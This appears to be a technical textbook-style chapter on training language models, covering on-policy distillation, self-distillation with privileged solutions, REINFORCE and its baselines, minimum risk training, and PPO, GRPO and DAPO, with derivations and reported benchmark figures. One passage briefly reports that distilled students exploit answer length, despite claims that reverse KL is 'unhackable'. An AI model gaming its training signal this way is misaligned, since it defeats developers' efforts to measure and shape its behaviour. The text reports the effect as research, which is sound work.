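Early in training, a student's answers may be too poor for the teacher to grade usefully. In an example from Jang and colleagues, a student was asked how many of 350 trees are not pines if 70% of them are pines. It wrote that one must subtract the number of pines from the total, then stopped. The teacher can penalise the student for stopping early, but it can't grade the missing calculation.

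Jang and colleagues give such students an easier target. They multiply the teacher's probability for each token by the student's probability raised to a power β, which falls to zero during training, and rescale the results to add up to 1. At first the target favours tokens that are probable under both models, and it gradually becomes the teacher's distribution. This raised a student's accuracy on school-level maths problems from 35.1% to 39.9%. In a programming test, a student solved 22.9% of problems at the first attempt after ordinary on-policy distillation, 26.9% after supervised fine-tuning, and 29.0% after on-policy distillation with the easier target.

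A good teacher can also fail when it has to continue a long prefix from the student. *On the Position Bias of On-Policy Distillation* (2026) had a 4-billion-parameter teacher complete answers that a 0.6-billion-parameter student had begun. The more the student had written, the less often the teacher reached the right result, until it did hardly better than the student. In terms of the DAgger bound, even the expert now had difficulty recovering from the student's mistakes.

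The same paper compared training on different parts of the answers. Grading only the first 30% of the tokens worked about as well as grading all of them, while grading only the last 30% taught the student almost nothing. Unreliable teaching may be only part of the reason, because the choice of approach usually comes early and later tokens often just carry it out. The paper's remedy gives the token at position t the extra weight

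1 − (Σₖ₍ₖ<ₜ₎ |Aₖ|) / (Σₖ₍ₖ<T₎ |Aₖ|)

where Aₖ is the ordinary weight of token k and T is the length of the answer. The factor falls from 1 at the beginning to 0 at the end, fastest where the two models disagree most. A 4-billion-parameter student was 6.9 points ahead on the 2025 AIME after ten updates with this change, but only 1.7 points ahead at the end of training, so the main benefit was speed.

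Other methods intervene before the student's output strays too far from the teacher's. Wu and colleagues have the teacher take over when the student generates a token that isn't among the teacher's most probable ones. The teacher continues the text until it generates a token that is among the student's most probable, and then the student resumes. Training uses reverse KL on the student's tokens and forward KL on the teacher's. A 1.7-billion-parameter student scored 3.28 points higher on average than with ordinary on-policy distillation, and its score after 60 updates was already higher than the ordinary method's after 279.

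Wang and colleagues, who found that teachers' predictions drift on student prefixes, also have the teacher restart from before the student's mistake. Their program compares the teacher's average probability for each reasoning step with a threshold, which is lower where the teacher is uncertain. If a step falls below the threshold, the program searches back for the sharpest drop in probability and has the teacher continue from just before it. The teacher doesn't read the faulty steps, so they can't influence its correction. The training text keeps those steps and adds a transition and the correction, so the student trains on an example of noticing an error and repairing it. The method improved reasoning scores by about 3% on average.

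A single token with an extreme weight can also dominate an update. If the teacher gave "walk" a probability of one in a billion in the earlier example, its weight would be −19 instead of −4.6. *Trust Region On-Policy Distillation* treats a token's weight as reliable with probability min(q/π, 1), which is 1% for "walk" with the original numbers. For the other tokens, it switches to forward KL on the teacher's most probable words, so the student learns what to write instead. A 1.5-billion-parameter student averaged 41.3% on three maths tests before distillation. Its average rose to 46.8% with ordinary distillation, 47.9% with extreme weights limited, and 49.9% with the full method, which also trains on text that the teacher begins. Using the truncated forward KL for every token lowered the average to 1.4%.

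These repairs raise the question of what the student learns from the teacher. *On the Position Bias of On-Policy Distillation* finds that the divergence between student and teacher fell by only about 20% before progress stopped. *Does On-Policy Distillation Really Distill?* finds substantial noise in the teacher's grades and attributes most of the improvement to suppressing low-probability tokens, an effect that a method without a teacher can imitate. *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* concludes that the teacher steers the student towards correct reasoning that the student could already produce, without extending the limits of its abilities.

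That paper also found that students exploit answer length. A low exact reverse KL over whole answers always means behaviour to which the teacher assigns high probability, which is why Thinking Machines Lab had called reverse KL "unhackable". However, training optimises sampled grades one token at a time and leaves out each token's effect on later ones.

### A teacher that has seen the answer

A developer without a stronger model can use the student as its own teacher. In on-policy self-distillation, the student receives only the problem, while a copy of it also receives a worked solution. The copy scores each token of the student's answer. The hope is that a model given the solution can identify where an attempt went wrong, even if it couldn't have solved the problem alone.

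This teacher has information that the student will never have, so the student cannot fully match its predictions. If the copy has been given the answer 17, it may assign high probability to "so the answer is 17" at a point where the student still has reason to check its work. Training on that prediction can teach the student to stop checking without teaching it how to find the answer.

Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, found that self-distillation with extra information lowered thinking models' accuracy by up to 17% in relative terms. They tested five Qwen3 and OLMo models on competition mathematics. *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) takes their result as evidence that the method can suppress verification and self-correction.

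Researchers disagree about whether the extra information causes the harm. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review, concludes that the harm comes from the kind of information rather than from self-distillation itself, since the same information that harms thinking models helps models trained only to follow instructions. *One Teacher, Many Views* (2026) supports this by showing that replacing one valid solution with another can greatly change the teacher's probabilities for the same student text. Averaging the teacher's predictions over several partial views of the solution worked better than showing it the whole solution. But *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that OLMo-3-7B-Think got worse even when its teacher saw only a final answer, and that altering the answers did not help, so the particular path of a worked solution can't fully explain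 the harm, at least for that model.

Qiu and Agarwal (2026), in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, tested separately what the teacher can do with a solution and what the student gains from it, using Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. On problems that the 4B model had failed twelve times, the solution raised the teacher's success rate from 1% to 64%. When the teacher had to continue from a student's error, the solution raised its success rate from 66% to 88.5%. But a model can use a solution to recover from a student's error without noticing the error. When asked whether a partial answer was correct so far, teachers with the solution flagged only 13 to 25.5% of the faulty ones, and the two larger models did worse at this with the solution than without it.

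Showing the teacher the solution helped the students little. Qwen3 models can reason at length in a separate thinking block or answer without one. When the teacher, the student and the final test all used the same mode, self-distillation brought no lasting improvement. The large gains came when a teacher in thinking mode graded a student that answered without a thinking block, and the teacher didn't need to see the solution. After 100 updates, 4B students whose teachers saw only the problem scored 15.2 points higher than those whose teachers also saw the solution. For 8B students, the difference was 8.6 points.

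Qiu and Agarwal call this "reasoning arbitrage", because the student picks up habits that the same model already has in its other mode. Their main training runs used only the first 1,024 tokens of each student answer, so showing the teacher a solution might help more when it grades the later parts of long answers. Still, earlier reports of gains from self-distillation are hard to interpret unless they include a comparison with a teacher that saw only the problem.

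Several proposed remedies keep the solution but limit its influence. *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation* lists methods that show the teacher less of the solution, give less weight to positions where the next token is uncertain, or train only on steps identified as errors. Training only on errors requires a reliable way to find them. *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search* (2026) argues that locating an error can require written reasoning, which a teacher that only assigns probabilities never produces.

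## REINFORCE: learning from a score on the whole output

On-policy distillation needs a teacher that can usefully grade every token the student writes. Many tasks have no such teacher, but a person or a program can still score the finished answer. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, showed how a network can learn from that score alone. In his method, REINFORCE, the network samples its actions at random, and training makes the sampled actions more likely in proportion to the score that follows.

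### The gradient of an average score

Let π(y | x) be the probability that the model writes the output y for the input x, and let r(y) be the score of that output, called the reward. Training should raise the average reward:

J = Σ_y π(y | x) r(y)

The sum runs over every possible output, so no computer can work it out directly. But the model's parameters affect only the probability of each output, not its reward. Differentiating therefore gives

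∇J = Σ_y r(y) ∇π(y | x) = E[r(y) ∇log π(y | x)], with y drawn from the model

The last step replaces ∇π with π ∇log π, as in the derivation of on-policy distillation. The log-probability of a sequence is a sum over its tokens, so

∇J = E[r(y) Σₜ ∇log π(yₜ | sₜ)]

where sₜ is the prefix before token yₜ. A single sampled output gives an unbiased estimate of this average. One update has three steps:

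1. The model writes an output, drawing each token at random from its own distribution.
2. A scorer gives the finished output a reward.
3. The update changes the log-probability of every token in the output in proportion to the reward.

REINFORCE doesn't differentiate the scoring rule, so the score can come from BLEU, a set of software tests or a person's rating. Williams proved that the average update follows the gradient of expected reward even when the only reward comes after many steps. Because the reward depends on the complete output, this gradient includes each token's effect on later tokens, an effect that on-policy distillation usually leaves out.

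### One update, with and without a baseline

The update is correct on average, but a single update can be far from that average. Suppose a model translates a greeting in two words, choosing "good" or "fine" and then "morning" or "day", each with probability 0.5. The four possible outputs are equally likely, and their average reward is 0.7.

One adjustable number, the log-odds of "good", controls each choice. When the model writes "good", the log-probability of that choice rises with the log-odds at a slope of 0.5. When it writes "fine", the slope is −0.5. The push on "good" is the reward times this slope. In the last column, training subtracts a baseline of 0.7 from the reward before multiplying.

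| Output | Reward | Push on "good", no baseline | Reward minus 0.7 | Push on "good", with baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| good morning | 1.0 | +0.50 | +0.3 | +0.15 |
| good day | 0.8 | +0.40 | +0.1 | +0.05 |
| fine morning | 0.6 | −0.30 | −0.1 | +0.05 |
| fine day | 0.4 | −0.20 | −0.3 | +0.15 |

If the model writes "fine day", the worst output, the reward is still positive, so an update without a baseline makes both words more likely. With a learning rate of 1, that update raises the probability of "fine day" from 25% to 30%, while an update with the baseline lowers it to 21%.

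In each column, the pushes average +0.10, the true gradient. Their variance, which measures how widely they scatter around that average, is 0.125 without the baseline and 0.0025 with it. Without the baseline, it would therefore take 50 times as many samples to estimate the gradient as precisely.

The baseline leaves the average unchanged because the probabilities of all outputs add up to 1. For any b that does not depend on the sampled output,

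E[b ∇log π(y | x)] = b Σ_y ∇π(y | x) = b ∇1 = 0

The reward minus the baseline estimates the advantage, or how much better the output did than expected. A single baseline for the whole output can still change a word's probability in the wrong direction. "Good day" scores above the baseline of 0.7, so the update makes "day" more likely after "good", although "morning" would have been better. A baseline of 0.9, the average reward once the first word is "good", would correct this.

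Williams's theory doesn't show how to choose a baseline, but experiments had convinced him that one based on recent rewards greatly speeds up learning. A baseline can also change the final result. Without one, if all rewards are positive, a network with only two possible outputs takes a kind of biased random walk and may settle permanently on the worse output.

### The model's own prefixes, and one number per output

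In REINFORCE, the current model writes every prefix it trains on. If it also samples at random in use, training and use draw prefixes from the same distribution, so there is no exposure bias. If it decodes greedily, it will still meet prefixes in different proportions than it did in training.

REINFORCE needs no expert to show how a garbled sentence should continue. It uses each sampled token as its own target, and the reward determines whether training makes that token more or less likely. Scoring with BLEU does require a reference translation, but only to compare with the finished output.

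A single score for the whole output gives the model very little information to learn from. Williams notes that REINFORCE spreads credit or blame evenly over all earlier steps, and found it especially slow for this reason. A model that starts from random parameters will also almost never write anything that earns a useful reward. Ranzato and colleagues point out that a trained language model is, on average, effectively choosing among about 50 words, compared with about 10,000 for an untrained one. They could not get plain REINFORCE to converge in a reasonable time on any of their text tasks.

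### MIXER: handing over the end first

Ranzato and colleagues' solution was MIXER, short for Mixed Incremental Cross-Entropy Reinforce. It first trains the model by teacher forcing for 20 or 25 passes through the data. The model then generates the last two or three words of each sequence itself and learns from the reward, while teacher forcing continues on the earlier words. The number of words it generates increases by two or three every five passes, until it generates the whole sequence.

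Having the model write only the last words at first keeps the search small, because there are far fewer ways to finish a correct headline with two words than to write all 15. Most of the headline is also already good enough to earn some reward. For the baseline, Ranzato and colleagues trained a linear predictor to estimate the reward from the network's internal state, so the baseline depends on the words so far.

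They tested MIXER on three tasks with recurrent networks and greedy decoding, using the evaluation metric itself as the reward.

| Task | Metric | Teacher forcing | MIXER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headline writing | ROUGE-2 | 13.01 | 16.22 |
| German–English translation | BLEU | 17.74 | 20.73 |
| Image captioning | BLEU | 27.8 | 29.16 |

On two of the three tasks, the other methods could not match MIXER's greedy output even with beam search. In translation, scheduled sampling gained 2.4 points without any reward, compared with MIXER's 3. In headline writing, it made the results worse, so the reward probably mattered more there.

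The gradual handover may be unnecessary for a model that already generates good text. In *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning*, Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues (2016) got equal or better captions when they let the pretrained model generate whole captions from the start.

### Minimum risk training

Researchers had long trained older translation systems by minimising risk, the expected loss of the system's output. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2015), in *Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation*, applied this to neural networks. If Δ(y, y*) is the loss of translation y against the reference y*, such as its BLEU score with a minus sign, the risk is

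R = Σ_(x, y*) Σ_y P(y | x) Δ(y, y*)

Minimising the risk, or expected loss, is the same as maximising the average reward. In an example from Shen and colleagues, a sentence has three possible translations with losses of −1.0, −0.3 and −0.5. A model that gives them probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 has a risk of −0.50. Changing the probabilities to 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2 lowers the risk to −0.83.

Real sentences have too many translations to list, so the program samples a set S and rescales the probabilities within it:

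Q(y | x) = P(y | x)^α / Σ_y′ P(y′ | x)^α, with y′ running over S

It then minimises the average loss under Q. Shen and colleagues used 100 samples per sentence and α = 0.005, which makes Q almost uniform. A translation a million times less probable than another still gets 93% of its weight. Differentiating the average loss under Q gives each translation the weight

α Q(y | x) (Δ(y, y*) − average loss under Q)

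so the other samples provide a baseline automatically.

Shen and colleagues began with a recurrent model trained by teacher forcing. Minimum risk training raised BLEU by 5.2 to 7.2 points on five Chinese–English test sets. BLEU rose much less from English to French (from 29.88 to 31.30) and from English to German (from 16.45 to 18.02). Shen and colleagues suggest that the Chinese data gave a better reward because each sentence had four reference translations instead of one. Two people compared 100 pairs of Chinese–English translations without knowing which system had produced them. They preferred minimum risk training in 54% and 53% of cases, and teacher forcing in 22% and 25%.

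This version was not fully on-policy, because Shen and colleagues always added the reference to the sampled set. Later researchers often left the reference out, since it can destabilise training by pulling the model towards text that the model would rarely generate.

Rescaling the probabilities also changes the objective. Choshen, Fox and colleagues proved in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (2019) that minimum risk training with sampled sets does not necessarily maximise the average reward. In their example, the reward is highest when a parameter equals 0.25, but training settles near 0.295. The reward there is only 0.4% lower, so the example proves that the flaw exists but doesn't show that it does much harm. Researchers have continued to use the method. *BLEURT Has Universal Translations* (2023), for example, uses it to study translation metrics.

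### Self-critical training

Rennie and colleagues replaced MIXER's learned baseline with the model's own greedy output. For each image, the model writes one caption by random sampling and another by greedy decoding. The weight on every word of the sampled caption is

r(sampled caption) − r(greedy caption)

Training makes a sampled caption more likely only if it scores higher than the caption the model would produce at test time. The method requires generating one extra caption per image, but there is no second predictor to train.

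The starting model had trained on correct captions, with scheduled sampling gradually replacing up to a quarter of the words. It scored 90.9 on CIDEr with greedy decoding. REINFORCE with MIXER's schedule but no baseline raised this to 101.9, the learned baseline to 104.9, and the greedy baseline to 106.3. With a stronger model that could attend to different parts of the image, the three methods averaged 110.4, 113.2 and 113.8 over four runs. In both models, adding the learned baseline improved the score more than switching from the learned baseline to the greedy one. On the official MSCOCO test, a combination of four models raised the best published CIDEr score from 104.9 to 114.7.

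The greedy caption's reward can differ from the average reward of the samples. Luo (2020), in *A Better Variant of Self-Critical Sequence Training*, drew five captions per image and used the average reward of the other four as the baseline for each. This lowered the variance of the gradient and raised a transformer's CIDEr score from 126.6 to 129.6, but the average gain over five runs with a different model was only 0.6 points. Using just one other sample as the baseline worked worse than using the greedy caption, because a single reward is too noisy an estimate of the average.

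Captioning researchers have kept this two-stage recipe. *Towards Retrieval-Augmented Architectures for Image Captioning* (2024) uses teacher forcing first and then REINFORCE with an average-reward baseline. However, it generates candidate captions with beam search instead of sampling them randomly from the model, so the derivation above does not strictly apply.

### Better prefixes or a better objective?

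MIXER, minimum risk training and self-critical training change both the prefixes and the objective, so their higher scores don't show that exposure bias caused the earlier errors. Results from Rennie and colleagues suggest that much of the improvement came from the objective. They trained the same captioning model with each of four metrics in turn as the reward. The table gives the change in each score from the starting model.

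| Reward | Change in CIDEr | Change in BLEU-4 | Change in ROUGE-L | Change in METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIDEr | +15.4 | +3.3 | +2.0 | +1.4 |
| BLEU | +3.5 | +4.6 | +1.6 | +0.5 |
| ROUGE-L | +6.8 | +3.0 | +3.1 | +0.4 |
| METEOR | −10.4 | −3.3 | −1.0 | +1.8 |

All four trained models learned from their own prefixes, and each beat the other three on the metric it had trained on. The one trained on METEOR scored below the starting model on the other three metrics. Ranzato and colleagues saw the same thing in headline writing, where MIXER scored 9.32 BLEU when trained on BLEU and 5.80 when trained on ROUGE, compared with 8.16 for teacher forcing.

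If exposure bias had been the main problem, removing it should have improved every metric, whichever one was used as the reward. But a poor reward can hide the benefit of removing it, so these results don't rule out some contribution from exposure bias.

Beam search raised the starting model's CIDEr score from 90.9 to 94.0 but did not improve the score of the model trained on CIDEr. Perhaps that model had learned to recover from its own choices, so comparing alternatives no longer helped. Training may also have concentrated probability on so few words that there were few alternatives left to compare. For a photograph of a boat beside a building, the starting models' best caption was "a blue of a building with a blue umbrella on it", and the average probability of its words was about 29%. After self-critical training, the best caption was clearly better, "a blue boat is sitting on the side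 of a building", and the average probability was about 82%.

### Did the rewards matter in translation?

By 2019, some translation researchers doubted that reinforcement learning was worth the effort. *Neural Machine Translation* (2019), a review, reports that stronger models had become hard to improve this way, and that in one system the gains in BLEU did not show up in human evaluation. Choshen and colleagues questioned whether the models were learning from the reward at all.

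A pretrained model mostly samples words it already considers likely. Suppose it gives one word a probability of 0.9, and every output earns a reward of 1. Nine times in ten, the model samples that word, and the update makes it slightly more likely. One time in ten, it samples something else, and an update nine times as large makes the favourite less likely. These changes cancel out on average, but with only a few samples the favourite will usually gain. Choshen and colleagues call this the peakiness effect, and argue that the sharper distribution could raise BLEU even if the reward carried no information.

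In simulations with a vocabulary of about 30,000 tokens, they gave the best token a reward of 2, ten initially likely tokens a reward of 1, and the rest nothing. After 100,000 updates, the best token had become the most probable only if it had started as the second most probable. In real models, the best token often starts lower than that. When their translation model did not rank the reference word first, it ranked that word fourth or lower about half the time.

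Choshen and colleagues trained a German–English transformer with rewards based on BLEU, and its BLEU score rose from 30.31 to 30.73. With a constant reward of 1, the score rose to 30.72. Subtracting a baseline, which should have helped if the reward mattered, stopped the model from learning. They concluded that the gains may come at least partly from the peakiness effect.

Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, suspected that these models had little left to learn from the reward. They used rewards to train two German–English transformers to translate TED talks. One had already been trained on the same TED data and the other on a different collection. The figures are BLEU scores on TED talks with a beam size of 5.

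| Further training | Model pretrained on TED talks | Model pretrained on other text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.12 | 20.35 |
| Constant reward | 34.13 | 20.35 |
| BLEU reward, no baseline | 34.24 | 22.62 |
| BLEU reward, average baseline | 34.40 | 24.53 |
| Minimum risk training, 5 samples | 34.68 | 27.08 |
| Teacher forcing on TED references | – | 29.38 |

For the model that was new to TED talks, the reward clearly mattered. A constant reward brought no real improvement at any learning rate tried, even though it sharpened the distribution more than any other method. Rescaling the BLEU rewards so that some became negative raised the score by almost a point, with slightly less sharpening. Sharpening alone does not easily explain these results. It still had some influence, because sampling at a lower temperature, which favours likely words, worked better than sampling at a higher one.

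Kiegeland and Kreutzer also found that reinforcement learning could move reference words up from the lowest ranks, especially with a higher temperature. This finding is a weaker reply to Choshen and colleagues, who had already pointed out that a word can rise many places among the low ranks without ever appearing in a translation.

Part of the original criticism still holds. No method gained much more than half a point for the model already trained on the TED data, and Kiegeland and Kreutzer accept that the benefit disappears when the feedback adds little to what the model has learned. They also agree that all of these methods would fail if training started from random weights. But the claim that rewards hardly matter does not hold in general. It remains unexplained why a constant reward worked for one group and not the other, though they used different data and computed their rewards differently.

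The constant reward also helps test exposure bias, because the model still trains on its own prefixes. Self-training also has the model learn from its own translations, but without a reward, and Kiegeland and Kreutzer found no real gain from that either. Training a model on its own mistakes is therefore not enough to improve it, and the training must also provide information about which continuations are better.

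Kiegeland and Kreutzer nevertheless believe that reinforcement learning reduced exposure bias. Before reinforcement learning, the model new to TED talks lost 0.25 BLEU when they widened the beam from 5 candidates to 50. Afterward, it lost almost nothing. Wang and Sennrich had linked the harm from wide beams to exposure bias and found fewer hallucinations after minimum risk training. But the difference in BLEU is small, and a sharper distribution would also make beam width matter less.

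Teacher forcing on the TED references did better than any of the reward-based methods, which used the same references only to compute BLEU. Kiegeland and Kreutzer therefore consider reward-based training most promising when developers can pretrain a model on existing translations and then collect scores for new text that has no reference translation.

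## TRPO, PPO and GRPO: limiting how far each update moves the model

REINFORCE trains a model using a score for each sampled output, and its derivation justifies only one update per batch of rollouts. Generating rollouts is slow, so developers want several updates from each batch. After the first update, however, the rollouts come from an older version of the model. They show how well that version's choices worked in the states it reached, but the updated model may reach different states. The same kind of mismatch causes exposure bias, where the states come from the training text instead of an earlier version of the model.

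Trust region policy optimization (TRPO), proximal policy optimization (PPO) and group relative policy optimization (GRPO) reuse rollouts but limit how far the model moves before it generates new ones.

### Old states, new choices

Let π_old be the model that wrote the rollouts and π the updated model. The advantage A(s, a) measures how much more reward the old model earns on average after choosing token a in state s than it earns from s overall. The new model's average reward is then exactly

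J(π) = J(π_old) + Σₜ E[A(sₜ, aₜ)], with states and tokens drawn from π

Evaluating this requires rollouts from the new model. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, replace it with a surrogate objective that needs only the old ones:

L(π) = J(π_old) + Σₜ E[rₜ A(sₜ, aₜ)], with states and tokens drawn from π_old

where rₜ = π(aₜ | sₜ) / π_old(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability ratio. If the old model chose a token 10% of the time in some state and the new model would choose it 20% of the time, the ratio is 2 and each occurrence counts double. The ratio corrects for the new model's different choices within a state, but nothing in L corrects for how often it reaches that state.

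Suppose the old model began 1% of its proofs with "Suppose not" and always completed those proofs correctly. An update raises the share to 50% but also makes the model fail every time it begins that way. Measured on the old rollouts, this failure reduces the reward by 1%, because only 1% of them contain the opening, but it reduces the reward by 50% when the updated model writes its own proofs.

### How large a step is safe

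The surrogate is reliable for small updates. Schulman and colleagues prove this by running the old and new models with the same random numbers, so that they choose the same token with probability at least 1 − α in every state. The surrogate correctly accounts for the first disagreement in a rollout, so an error requires at least two disagreements, and the possible error is therefore proportional to α². Making an update ten times smaller reduces the expected gain about tenfold and the possible error a hundredfold, so a small enough step that raises the surrogate L also raises the true reward.

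In terms of the KL divergence, the guarantee is

J(π) ≥ L(π) − C × maxₛ KL(π_old ‖ π in state s), with C = 4γA_max / (1 − γ)²

Here A_max is the largest possible size of an advantage, positive or negative, and γ is a discount that gives later rewards less weight. The term 1/(1 − γ) acts as a horizon, so this bound contains the horizon squared, like the one for behaviour cloning. With γ = 0.99, the horizon is 100 steps and C is 39,600 times A_max. For a text of T tokens without a discount, the same argument limits the error to 2A_max T²α². If T is 1,000 and A_max is 1, keeping that limit to 0.02 requires the two models to agree on all but one token in 10,000.

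Training with such a large penalty would make every step tiny. Schulman and colleagues therefore replace the penalty with a fixed limit on the average KL divergence, set at 0.01 for each update, and maximise L within that limit. This gives up the formal guarantee, but in their tests TRPO taught simulated robots to hop and walk. A closely related method with a fixed step size did not get either robot to move forward, even with the best step size they found.

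To find the best step within the limit, TRPO must calculate how parameter changes affect the KL divergence. A full table of these effects would have one entry for each pair of parameters. That is about a billion entries for the largest network in the paper, which had 33,500 parameters, and about 5 × 10¹⁹ for a model with 7 billion. TRPO avoids storing the table by doing about ten extra calculations per update, each requiring roughly as much computation as a gradient. These would take over 90% of the computation if done on all the data, but using a tenth of the data reduces their total to about that of one gradient. TRPO then tries successively smaller steps until one improves the surrogate and stays within the limit, because without this search an update occasionally ruined the policy.

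### PPO's clipped objective

PPO replaces the explicit limit with a change to the objective that ordinary gradient training can handle. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, considered TRPO too complicated, and incompatible with dropout and with networks that share parameters between the policy and other predictions. For each action, PPO maximises

min(rₜAₜ, clip(rₜ, 1 − c, 1 + c) Aₜ)

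where clip replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest end of it. (Papers usually write ε for c.) With c = 0.2, the range is 0.8 to 1.2.

| Ratio | Advantage | Without clipping | With clipping | Smaller value | Further push on the token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | +1 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.2 | None |
| 1.5 | −1 | −1.5 | −1.2 | −1.5 | Down |
| 0.5 | +1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | Up |
| 0.5 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.8 | −0.8 | None |

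In the first row, the token has a positive advantage and is already 50% more likely than before. The objective stays at 1.2 however much the ratio grows, so its gradient is zero. In the second row, the token has a negative advantage but has become more likely anyway, perhaps as a side effect of updates to other tokens, and training still pushes its probability down. PPO therefore stops pushing a token's probability once it has moved far enough in the right direction, but still corrects moves in the wrong direction.

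The clip limits each update less strictly than TRPO's constraint does. All tokens share the same parameters, so updates for other tokens can push one token's ratio far outside the clipping range. If the ratio moves in the direction the advantage favours, the clip does not bring it back. The clip also has no effect on the first update after a batch of rollouts, because every ratio is then 1.

Clipping still worked better than the alternatives that Schulman and colleagues tried on seven simulated robot tasks. They scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82, and the best version with a KL penalty averaged 0.74. Using neither averaged −0.39, because on one task the policy ended up much worse than random.

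### The value model

PPO usually estimates advantages with a value model, a second network that reads a state and predicts the reward still to come. Training reduces the squared error of its predictions. Let V(s) be its prediction and Rₜ the reward at step t. The surprise at that step is

δₜ = Rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

and the advantage adds up this surprise and the later ones, with decreasing weight:

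Aₜ = δₜ + (γλ)δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

In the earlier example of a two-word greeting, the average reward was 0.7 at the start and 0.9 after "good", and "good day" scored 0.8. An accurate value model would give surprises of +0.2 for "good" and −0.1 for "day" (with γ = 1), which are the advantages when λ = 0. When λ = 1, "good" gets +0.1, the final reward minus the initial prediction, and "day" still gets −0.1. Either way, training makes "day" less likely after "good", whereas a single baseline of 0.7 made it more likely. A low λ reduces random variation but relies more on the value model being right.

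### A reward at the end and a reference model

Developers who adapted PPO to language models usually had no reward for individual tokens. They had a reward model, a network trained on people's comparisons of finished answers, which scores the complete text. They also added a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the model as it was after supervised fine-tuning. In *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the Chinese AI company DeepSeek gives the standard form, in which each token receives

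Rₜ = score (last token only) − β log(π(aₜ | sₜ) / π_ref(aₜ | sₜ))

Over many sampled answers, the sum of the logarithms averages to the reverse KL divergence from the reference model. The clip limits only the change since the latest rollouts, so a thousand small updates can still take the model a long way. The penalty limits how far the model moves from the reference model in total.

If training could reach the exact optimum, the probability of each answer y would be proportional to

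π_ref(y | x) × exp(score(y) / β)

With β = 0.1, one extra point of score multiplies an answer's odds by about 22,000. An approach that the reference model uses occasionally can therefore become the trained model's usual one, but an approach that the reference model would take once in 10³⁰ attempts will still practically never occur. The penalty keeps rollouts among states that the reference model might plausibly visit, but it also reduces exploration.

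This restriction also limits a mismatch between how the reward model is trained and how it is used. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) explains that developers train the reward model on answers from the reference model, so its scores may be wrong on very different text. As an alternative that resembles DAgger, DeepSeek also explored retraining the reward model on the current model's answers, mixed with 10% of earlier data, and then making the current model the new reference.

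An answer key or test suite has no such limits, since it marks an unusual correct solution as reliably as an ordinary one. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* therefore drops the penalty for tasks with a verifiable reward, which also saves the memory and computation that the reference model needs. *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, drops it too, on the grounds that a model learning to reason at length has to move far from where it started.

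### GRPO compares answers to the same question

The value model in PPO is typically about as large as the language model itself. It is also hard to train when the only score comes at the end, because it must learn from that one number what every prefix was worth. DeepSeek introduced GRPO to do without it. The model writes a group of G answers to the same question, and every token in answer i gets the advantage

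Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation

If four answers receive rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so the correct answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73 and each wrong answer gets −0.58. GRPO puts these advantages into PPO's clipped objective, which it averages over the tokens of each answer and then over the answers. It subtracts the KL penalty from this objective instead of from the reward, which keeps the penalty out of the advantages.

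*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that GRPO reduces the number of model copies in memory from three to two, but often samples far more answers per prompt. Using 64 answers per question and β = 0.04, DeepSeek improved its 7-billion-parameter model from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems. It used each batch of rollouts for only one update, so every ratio was 1 and the clip had no effect. This result therefore supports comparing answers within a group, but not PPO's limit on the size of updates.

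GRPO has no value model, so it cannot distinguish good tokens from bad ones within an answer. DeepSeek also tried scoring each reasoning step separately, which gives some feedback on the parts of an answer but requires a model that can evaluate steps.

If all the answers in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero, and *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) points out that only the KL term is left to change the model. This happens often. With 16 answers per question, a model that solves a problem 1% of the time gets every answer wrong in 85% of groups, and one that solves it 90% of the time gets every answer right in 19% of groups. This explains why Li and colleagues trained their GRPO baseline for software tasks on a small subset that emphasises moderately difficult tasks, where groups are more likely to contain both successes and failures.

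*DAPO* remedies this by sampling until the batch contains only mixed groups. This was the last of its five changes to GRPO. Training started from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, and the scores are percentages on the 2024 AIME.

| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 30 |
| + ignore answers cut off at the length limit | 36 |
| + raise the upper clipping limit | 38 |
| + penalise answers gradually as they near the length limit | 41 |
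| + give every token equal weight | 42 |
| + use only mixed groups | 50 |

DeepSeek's own reinforcement learning on the same base model had reached 47. The team added the changes one after another, so the size of each gain may depend on the order. Still, the choice of training examples apparently mattered as much as the form of the update.

### Biases from averaging and normalising

GRPO averages over the tokens of each answer before it averages over answers. If one wrong answer has 100 tokens and another has 1,000, both with an advantage of −0.58, each token gets a weight of −0.0058 in the shorter answer but only −0.00058 in the longer one. GRPO therefore favours longer answers among the wrong ones and shorter answers among the correct ones. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* argues that this bias contributed to the steadily longer answers that many researchers had taken as a sign of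 growing reasoning ability. The paper found the same averaging in all five open-source PPO programs it checked, although PPO's published objective does not contain it.

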